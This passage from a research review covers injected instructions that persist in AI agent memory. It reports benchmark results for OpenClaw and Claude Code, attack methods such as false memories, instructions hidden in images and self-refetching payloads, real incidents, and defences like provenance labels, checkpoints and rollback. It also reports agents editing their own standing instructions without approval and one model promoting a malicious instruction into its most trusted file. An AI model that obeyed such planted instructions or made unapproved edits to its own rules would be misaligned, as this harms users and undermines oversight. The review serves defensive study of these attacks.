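The false memories that Zhang and colleagues tested were more likely than arbitrary ones to succeed at the last step, affecting a later session. They wrote 200 candidate cases, inserted each false memory directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour. They also wrote each later request to be relevant to the planted memory. This may be why the attack still succeeded 85.7% of the time when they replaced OpenClaw's memory files with a searchable database, even though retrieved state re-entered the agent's context only about half the time in the experiment by Xie and colleagues.

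Zhang and colleagues also had the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, this reduced the full attack's success from 75.0% to 1.8%, because the agent nearly always revealed something about the attack. The request did much less to prevent the agent from saving the false memory, which it still did in 67.9% of cases. The report gave the user a chance to notice and delete the memory, but there might be nobody reading it during a background check.

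### Tests on OpenClaw and Claude Code

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of widely used agents. It tests OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two models. In one example, an expense report names Northstar Travel as the company to reimburse, but an imported note tells the agent to use Harbor Clearing in future summaries. The researchers then remove the note and start a new session. When the user asks for a routine summary, the agent names Harbor Clearing.

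In 192 of the benchmark's 288 cases, the attacker's rule is in outside content. The table gives the results for those 192 cases, each run three times per agent and model.

| Agent and model | Kept the rule in memory | Followed it later, if kept | Followed it, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
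| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

Wang, Feng and colleagues emphasise the middle column, which leaves out cases where the agent didn't keep the rule. The last column is the better estimate of how often the whole attack worked, and the one to compare with the 41.9% from Xie and colleagues.

In 55.7% of the cases where the agent had kept the rule, it followed the attacker's choice and completed the user's task without visibly strange behaviour. An employee who only checked that the summary was complete would have no reason to suspect anything.

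The setup helped the attacker, however. The user's first request explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the researchers sent one follow-up message if the agent didn't save the attacker's rule. A separate test on Claude Code, with a single exposure and no follow-up, suggests how much this mattered. The agent kept a rule about ranking products in 50% of cases with GPT-5 and 40% with Gemini, compared with 92% and 83% of attempts for rules with that kind of goal in the main benchmark. The cases were different, so the missing follow-up may not explain the whole gap.

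The results for ranking rules also differ most from those of Xie and colleagues, who found that planted preferences worked only 6.8% of the time. In *MemHarmBench*, agents followed a retained ranking rule about 53% of the time. Even in the harder test with a single exposure, Claude Code ranked the attacker's product first in 35% of all cases with GPT-5 and 25% with Gemini. One likely reason for the higher rates is that the user had asked the agent to adopt a convention, so the planted rule seemed to have the user's approval. The two studies also used different models and agents, and neither tested which difference mattered.

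In another test, the attacker's instruction was inside a product image on a web page. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5 later followed it in 40.0% of cases, almost as often as when the same words appeared as text (42.5%). With an image without the instruction, the agent made the choice the attacker wanted in 2.5% of cases. A filter that reads only text would miss the instruction in the image.

### How long planted text lasts

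Wang, Feng and colleagues also tested whether unrelated work weakens a planted rule. After four ordinary sessions on Claude Code, the rate at which the agent followed the ranking rule fell from 35% to 30% with GPT-5 and from 25% to 20% with Gemini. In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) found that planted memories could still work after 100 harmless sessions. The attacks were triggered when the user discussed something sensitive, such as tax or health, and made a simulated email assistant send that information to the attacker.

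Piet and colleagues tested four kinds of memory. With the most vulnerable kind, attacks succeeded up to 85% of the time on GPT-5 mini and up to 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are estimates of what a well-prepared attacker could do, because the attacker knew the assistant's instructions and how its memory worked, and a program refined each attack repeatedly on a training copy of the assistant.

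Some memory systems delete old text to make room for new text, which should eventually remove a planted instruction. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) got around this by planting an instruction that made the agent return to the attacker's web page and copy the text again. Ordinary injections disappeared as the memory filled up, but this one remained throughout a test of more than 20 rounds. The agent carried recent text forward word for word, so this result is closer to a resumed chat than to the experiments with saved notes.

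The attack's success depended heavily on how the agent recorded its experience. It succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its history unchanged, about 12% when the agent stored reflections on its experience, and between 3% and 15% when the agent stored a more refined record of lessons. Rewriting the history removed many of the planted instructions, but Yang and colleagues rightly point out that 15% is too high to count as a defence. They designed the attack to preserve an instruction, and rewriting might do little against a false account number, because a good summary would keep that kind of detail.

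Yang and colleagues also exposed the agent to the planted text many times. In the tests with searchable memory, the agent worked through 300 tasks that led it to the attacker's pages, and its memory ended up with about 240 copies of the text. An attacker who sends one email to a company could not count on that much exposure.

### Filters and stored injections

A filter has two chances to catch an injection that has to pass through memory, when the text arrives and when a later session loads it. Xie and colleagues tested four filters at both points. The second column of results covers only injections that the agent had saved and the new session had loaded.

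| Filter | Flagged on arrival | Flagged in the later session |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| PromptGuard | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| PIGuard | 14.8% | 36.2% |

Llama Guard mainly looks for harmful content, so its low rates are not surprising. PromptGuard's results are stranger, because it flagged 89% of the clean text in one of Jia and colleagues' tests. It seems to respond more to a text's style than to whether it is an attack. Xie and colleagues did not report how often the filters flagged harmless memories, so even PIGuard's 36.2% may be less useful than it looks.

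The trained emails were also hard to detect. DataSentinel, the detector that uses a secret word, missed 91.6% of them. Zhang and colleagues also tried AgentDoG, which examines the agent's whole record of actions instead of the email alone. It missed 93.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on the Claude Code agent. Saving a note is normal for a personal assistant, so the record of an attack may contain little that looks wrong.

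Yang and colleagues tested three defences that change the prompt, and attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time against each. One was spotlighting, but their prompt put delimiters around only the web page, not the retrieved memory. The experiment therefore tested spotlighting with memory treated as trusted, and doesn't show whether it would work if developers put delimiters around the memory too.

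### The record of incidents

Laboratory results don't show how often injected instructions outlast a session in deployed products. The best available record is the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues collected, although many were researchers' demonstrations. They count persistence in none of the three cases from 2023, five of the twelve from 2024, and twelve of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. Their text also gives six for 2024, but their list of incidents contains five.

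They distinguish two main kinds of persistence. In one, the attacker's text stays in a source that the agent may retrieve again, such as an email or shared document. In the other, the text enters the agent's long-term memory and returns in every session. The table gives counts of the incidents in their list.

| Period | Incidents | Source that must be retrieved | Agent's own memory | Other persistence |
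|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated against email assistants in March 2024, is an example of the first kind. The malicious email stayed in the mailbox, and when an assistant retrieved it, the assistant copied the instructions into an outgoing message, which carried them to the recipient's mailbox. Clearing the assistant's memory would not have removed the instructions, because they were stored in the mailbox.

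SpAIware, from September 2024, is an example of the second. A web page caused ChatGPT to save the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory, and ChatGPT then sent data to the attacker in later conversations, whatever the user asked about. A demonstration the following month planted a memory that made ChatGPT check a public page for new instructions, so the attacker could change what ChatGPT did without planting anything else.

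The rising total is weaker evidence of a trend than it appears. The first kind includes EchoLeak because the email remained available afterwards, although the attack needed only one session to steal data. One of the two "other" cases is Reprompt, whose persistence Brodt and colleagues describe as limited to the session. The share of incidents that attacked the agent's own memory was roughly level, at two of 12 in 2024 and four of 21 in the later period. The incidents are also a selection of prominent cases, so they show that such attacks have worked on real products, but not how common the attacks are.

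### How closely the test agents resemble products

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result, as the table shows.

| Study | Agent | How the attacker's text arrived | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Test agent similar to OpenClaw | A request to the agent | 41.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | Test agents built with two developer toolkits | Ordinary interaction with the agent | 97–100% for unsafe tool choice |
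| Wang, Feng and colleagues | OpenClaw and Claude Code | Outside content, with a request to adopt a convention | 49.5–62.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenClaw, and an agent built with Claude Code's development kit | One email, checked in the background | 87.5% and 71.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Purpose-built web agent | Web pages, over many tasks | About 77% with unchanged history, 3–15% with rewritten history |
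| Piet and colleagues | Simulated email assistant | One email | Up to 85% or 100%, depending on the model |

The results from OpenClaw and Claude Code deserve the most weight, because the researchers used the products' own memory systems. The success rates on them were no lower than on the purpose-built agent of Xie and colleagues, so persistence is not limited to simplified test agents. But the tests left out some protections a firm might have, since the attack emails started in the inbox, with no spam filter to pass, and nobody reviewed the agent's memory between sessions. *MemHarmBench* also measured what the agent wrote in a document, such as the wrong company to reimburse, not whether anyone then paid it.

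None of the six studies tested Opus 5 or Fable 5.1, the Claude models that did well in Gray Swan's benchmark. Those models would probably save fewer planted instructions. They might be less resistant to false facts than to instructions, because a model that has learned to ignore commands in an email could still save a new account number as a fact.

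## Removing injected instructions from stored state

To ensure that ending a session also ends the compromise, the firm needs some control over what the assistant saves, a record of where each note came from, an expiry or review process for doubtful notes, and a clean version to restore. Each of these measures can interfere with learning, which is the purpose of an agent's memory, because much of what an agent usefully learns comes from other people's text.

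### Controlling what the agent saves

The strictest rule lets an agent read its memory but never change it. This blocks the second of the four stages of a stored injection, so the last two can't follow. But the employee has to type every lasting preference into a file by hand. A looser rule, much like Dongol's session fence, would withdraw the tool for saving notes once the assistant has read untrusted text. The assistant could still save the employee's preference for short summaries, but not a supplier's new delivery times.

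Xie and colleagues argue for controls on stored state because a passage can look harmless when it arrives and do damage only after the agent has saved it. *Bad Memory* recommends explicit review of any change to the files that guide an agent in every session. This conflicts with how people may want a self-improving agent to work. In that study's invented workspace, the agent had standing instructions to save anything useful without asking first, because the user disliked such questions.

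Filtering what the agent saves interrupts nobody, but it misses false statements that contain no instructions. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted such statements, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. The filter blocked none of the 360 false memories, though it had caught 83% of indirect injections in a separate test. The false memories made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the agent's accuracy on questions about its user from 85% to 30%. A better filter probably wouldn't help much, since a false account number looks just like a true one. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also reports that existing injection defences only partly cover memory poisoning.

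### Recording where each entry came from

The software has to record a note's origin when the agent saves it, because the wording may not show it later. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that summarises a web page in its own words, which makes the note look like the agent's own work. The defence in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore uses the platform's records to decide what a memory may authorise, regardless of how the memory is worded.

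*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such records. Six models each acted as an office assistant in five runs of 60 simulated sessions, with 150 planted items per model in the documents they read. In one version, the model could see a label with each memory's source. In another, the software also enforced the labels by stopping untrusted memories from starting actions and asking the user to confirm any untrusted value before the agent acted on it. The last two columns give the share of requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user when there was no attack.

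| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, labels shown | Attack success, labels enforced | Completed unaided, no defence | Completed unaided, labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
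| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 86% |

Labels alone were nearly enough to stop attacks on four models but had little effect on Llama. Under enforcement, attacks succeeded only when the simulated user confirmed a false value. That user approved 10% of bad requests, and when Motwani raised this to 50%, the attack success rate on Llama rose to 15%. The planted texts were simple and not adapted to the defence.

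All six models fell to 86% because the simulation included 15 genuine facts from outside documents, and the user had to confirm each one once, in about 105 requests. The software then treated the fact as if the user had supplied it. The number of confirmations therefore depends on how many outside facts there are, not on how often the agent uses them. A firm with forty suppliers might have to confirm forty sets of bank details, and then any changes, which seems reasonable for an assistant that makes payments. But the simulated user always knew the right answer, and a real employee might check a false fact against the same email it came from.

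Some models were safer partly because they saved less. Haiku 5.5 kept 6% of the planted items but saved only three of eight genuine payment accounts. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight.

Memory software often merges entries on the same subject, which can make their trust labels inaccurate. When labels were visible but not enforced, merging could cause the user's own statement to be labelled untrusted, and the agent would then ask for the same detail again. Such repeats made up 80 of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate solved the problem.

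Software can also rank untrusted memories lower instead of blocking them. Each memory's score is its similarity to the question plus a bonus if its source is trusted. In the system that Karunanidhi tested, the original bonus could overcome a similarity gap of at most 0.175, but the false memories gained 0.32 by resembling the expected questions. A larger bonus raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when most untrusted content was harmless. When the right answers also came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell to 4% because trusted entries displaced them. The office assistant would have this problem with prices, which it learns from suppliers' emails.

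### Expiry

An expiry date limits how long an injected entry can stay in an agent's memory. Motwani's software deleted untrusted entries after 20 sessions unless the user had confirmed them. This also removed genuine facts that the agent needed later. With the defence, Sonnet, Gemini and Llama lacked a needed detail in 1% to 4% of requests, compared with none without it. Expiry also doesn't protect against entries that are used before they expire, such as a false account number that the assistant uses the next morning.

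The software also has to store a note's expiry date separately from its text. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's document whose payment instructions are valid only until 30 June. If the agent saves the instructions without the date, it may still follow them in July.

### Whether agents clean up their own files

An agent could also review its own memory and delete whatever looks planted. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues tested agents whose workspace files already contained malicious instructions. They ran ten trials in each setting, using Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

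One planted instruction, in a file that loads automatically, told the agent to add code to new programs that would print the user's private key. Another, in a file of coding preferences, told it to use an outdated software package with known vulnerabilities. A third, in a file of general behaviour rules, told it to recommend a particular credit card. Each instruction was in a different file, so the results can't separate the effect of the goal from that of the file.

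In the repeated-attack test, the agent did a task that could trigger the planted instruction, then an unrelated task in a new session, then another task that could trigger it. The files persisted across all three tasks. The table gives the attack's success rate in the first and third tasks, and the share of runs in which the planted text was still in the files at the end.

| Model | Key: success | Key: text survived | Package: success | Package: text survived | Card: success | Card: text survived |
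|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 60%, then 100% | 100% | 80%, then 10% | 100% | 10%, then 0% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0%, then 0% | 100% | 70%, then 90% | 100% | 0%, then 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30%, then 0% | 0% | 0%, then 0% | 100% | 40%, then 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, then 0% | 20% | 80%, then 10% | 100% | 100%, then 90% | 100% |

The researchers also ran a single-session test and another in which the two triggering tasks involved different attacks. The next table gives the averages. For the last column, both planted texts had to survive.

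| Model | One session: success | Same attack: success | Same attack: text survived | Different attacks: success | Different attacks: both survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 63.3% | 43.3% | 86.7% | 52.5% | 81.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 30.0% | 26.7% | 96.7% | 18.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 15.0% | 50.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% | 41.6% | 40.0% |

In the repeated-attack test, attacks on Opus had a mean success rate of only 26.7%, but the planted text survived in 96.7% of runs. This was partly because Opus often flagged the text and left the user to delete it. Opus never exposed the key or recommended the card, but it removed the planted text in only one of the 20 runs that tested those two attacks. It mostly obeyed the package instruction, so flagging doesn't explain why that text survived.

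Asking the user before removing injected instructions is defensible, because the files belong to the user and the agent could be wrong. But the instructions remain for the next session, which might use a weaker model. In the single-session test, Haiku exposed the key in 80% of trials and Opus in none.

Other models did remove planted text. GPT-5.2 deleted the key instruction in every repeated-attack run and GPT-5.5 in eight of ten, and both added their own rules against exposing secrets. Haiku deleted the card instruction in four runs of ten, in one of them noting that it contradicted the user's existing rule on brand neutrality. These edits removed the attack, but the agent made them to its own standing instructions without approval.

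In the single-session and repeated-attack tests, GPT-5.2 never installed the vulnerable package, but it didn't recognise the instruction as malicious. It moved the instruction from the preferences file to AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, which loads at the start of every session. It then told the user to install the package. The attack's success rate was therefore recorded as zero, even though moving the instruction could make later sessions more dangerous.

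Haiku often skipped the second installation because the package was already there, so the falling success rates for the package don't show growing resistance. Haiku's success rate for the key rose partly because its first program already contained the malicious code, which made the instruction look normal. Cleaning only the memory file at that point would have left a copy of the code in the project.

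With only ten trials, the rise from 70% to 90% for Opus could be chance. Three of the twelve success rates were 20 points lower in the first task of the repeated-attack test than in the single-session test, even though the task was the same. The order of different attacks seemed to matter more. Opus installed the package in 70% of runs when that attack came before the key attack, and in none when it came after. The researchers suggest that an obvious attack may make a model more suspicious of the next one.

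Gadgil and colleagues also found that untrusted outside content rarely got these agents to overwrite their own memory files. They therefore started with the text already planted, as could happen if a user copied instructions from a public website. In *MemHarmBench*, Claude Code usually kept the attacker's rule, but the user had asked it to adopt a convention. The emails that worked for Zhang and colleagues came from a model trained to write them. The attempts in *Bad Memory* were preliminary and have no published success rate, so they suggest that simple attacks often fail at this step but don't show whether better ones would.

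### Repairing or restoring memory

Someone who knows that an agent's memory is poisoned can try to remove only the bad entries. Chen and colleagues tested this with 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, model and memory software. They gave each agent a neutral clean-up request that didn't identify the planted memory. On average, the agents removed the planted memory in 86.3% of poisoned cases and kept every required good memory in 62.5%, but did both in only 56.1%. With GPT-5.5 and the same memory software, OpenClaw did both 93.3% of the time and Hermes, another agent, 24.0%.

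Recording where memories came from makes repair more precise. When Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item, no planted entries remained in the memories labelled by origin. Without labels, between 67% and 93% of the saved planted entries remained. But the labels covered whole sessions, so withdrawing one bad email would also delete genuine facts the agent had noted in the same session. Motwani did not measure that loss.

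The alternative is to go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy from before the compromise. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared what checkpoints restore in five systems for building or running agents.

| System | What a checkpoint can restore | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation, intermediate results and pending steps | Project files and running programs |
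| CrewAI | Task progress, results and the agents' memory | Project files and running programs |
| Hermes | Project files and the latest turn of the conversation | Running programs and files outside the project |
| Cline | Project files, task history or both | Running programs and files outside the project |
| E2B | The sandbox's files, working memory and running programs | Anything stored outside the sandbox |

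If the checkpoint doesn't cover the office assistant's notes, the false payment details will survive. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that rewinding a conversation doesn't undo changes to files, whereas checkpoints of the whole system have restored the files. Partial restoration can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent could return to an infected version of a project while keeping its record that a later, clean version passed a security check.

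Traces of an injected instruction can remain even on the server that runs the model, which may keep intermediate computations from text the agent has discarded. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests on seven families of open models in which these leftover computations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. This happens only if the server keeps a session's computations after a rollback, so starting a new server session should avoid it.

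### Restoring a service with fewer abilities

A restored or rebuilt system usually still has the vulnerability the attacker exploited. *Survivor* (Chevalier, Plaquin and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem for Linux services such as web servers and databases. Survivor regularly saves each service's state and logs which files the service changes. When an intrusion detector raises an alert, Survivor restores the service and those files to their last state before the first alert. Before the service restarts, Survivor removes some of its permissions so that an attacker who gets back in can do less. These restrictions stay in place until administrators fix the vulnerability.

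Administrators decide in advance how costly each restriction would be, and Survivor rejects any that would disable a core function. It scores each remaining restriction as

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-c)$$

where $p$ is the restriction's effectiveness, $c$ its cost to the service and $w$ the risk from the attack, each between 0 and 1. In one test, ransomware attacked a service that stores programmers' code. Making nearly all files read-only had $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.8$, while protecting only the most important projects had 0.3 for both. At a high risk of 0.8, the first option scores 0.76 and the second 0.38, so Survivor made the files read-only. People could still download code but not upload it. At a low risk of 0.3, the scores are 0.41 and 0.58. When the detector wrongly rated the attack as unlikely, Survivor therefore chose the weaker option, and the ransomware encrypted many of the other projects.

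In a separate test with four malware programs and one other attack, Survivor restored the service every time, and the restrictions withstood reinfection. The researchers had matched those restrictions to the attacks, so the test shows that suitable restrictions work, but it doesn't show that Survivor would always find them.

A firm could treat the office assistant the same way. After restoring the assistant's notes, the firm could let it read mail and draft replies, but not save payment details or send attachments outside the company. Even if the assistant read the planted email again, it could not repeat the worst of the attack.

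*SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for agents. It includes the agent's memory in its checkpoints and restores the latest one when it detects an attack. It then withdraws the agent's most destructive tools and, after further attacks, removes network access and other abilities. After a set number of safe actions, such as five, it begins to return them. Survivor's approach of waiting for a fix is safer, because the planted text may still be there after five safe actions.

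On an agent that kept learned skills in memory, SafeHarness reduced average attack success from 60.9% to 38.0% with one version of DeepSeek. The reduction reflects the combined effect of its filters, action checks and rollback. Memory attacks were among the hardest to stop, and the agent still behaved unsafely in about 56% of those cases. SafeHarness restores a checkpoint only after a language model identifies an injection, so an attack that the model misses triggers no recovery.

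### What recovery cannot undo

Restoring a clean version requires knowing when the compromise began. Survivor relies on the detector's first alert, so if the intruder arrived earlier, the "clean" version may already be compromised. Piet and colleagues found that a planted memory can stay dormant through many harmless sessions. Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default, so the last clean one may be gone by the time anyone notices. A record of origin helps here too, because the firm can look up when the assistant saved the false note and which email it came from.

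If the firm restores the notes from three weeks ago, it also loses everything the assistant has learned since, including corrections from the employee. Survivor reduces the loss by restoring only the files that the compromised service changed, but that helps little if an agent keeps everything in one memory file. The firm also has to remove the planted email before it restores the notes, or the assistant may read the email and save the false details again.

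Restoring a checkpoint cannot recall a contract that the assistant has emailed to a stranger. Some outside actions are reversible, such as an order that the supplier agrees to cancel. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, a recovery system that records compensating actions and carries them out during a rollback. It works only if those actions exist and succeed, and none can undo the disclosure of the contract. In such cases, it is more useful to hold outside actions for a check before they take effect. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites evidence that this reduces irreversible mistakes, though it makes the agent slower.

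Restoration can also cause new harm, because the agent forgets what it has already done. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested an agent that returned to a checkpoint from just before a payment. It paid again in all ten trials, but made no duplicate payments in ten trials without a restoration. The bank's check for duplicates didn't help, because the model generated a new reference number each time. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent, which software would check after every restoration. They have not yet built this. Until a firm has such a log, someone should compare the restored assistant's pending tasks with the bank's records and the sent mail before letting it act again.
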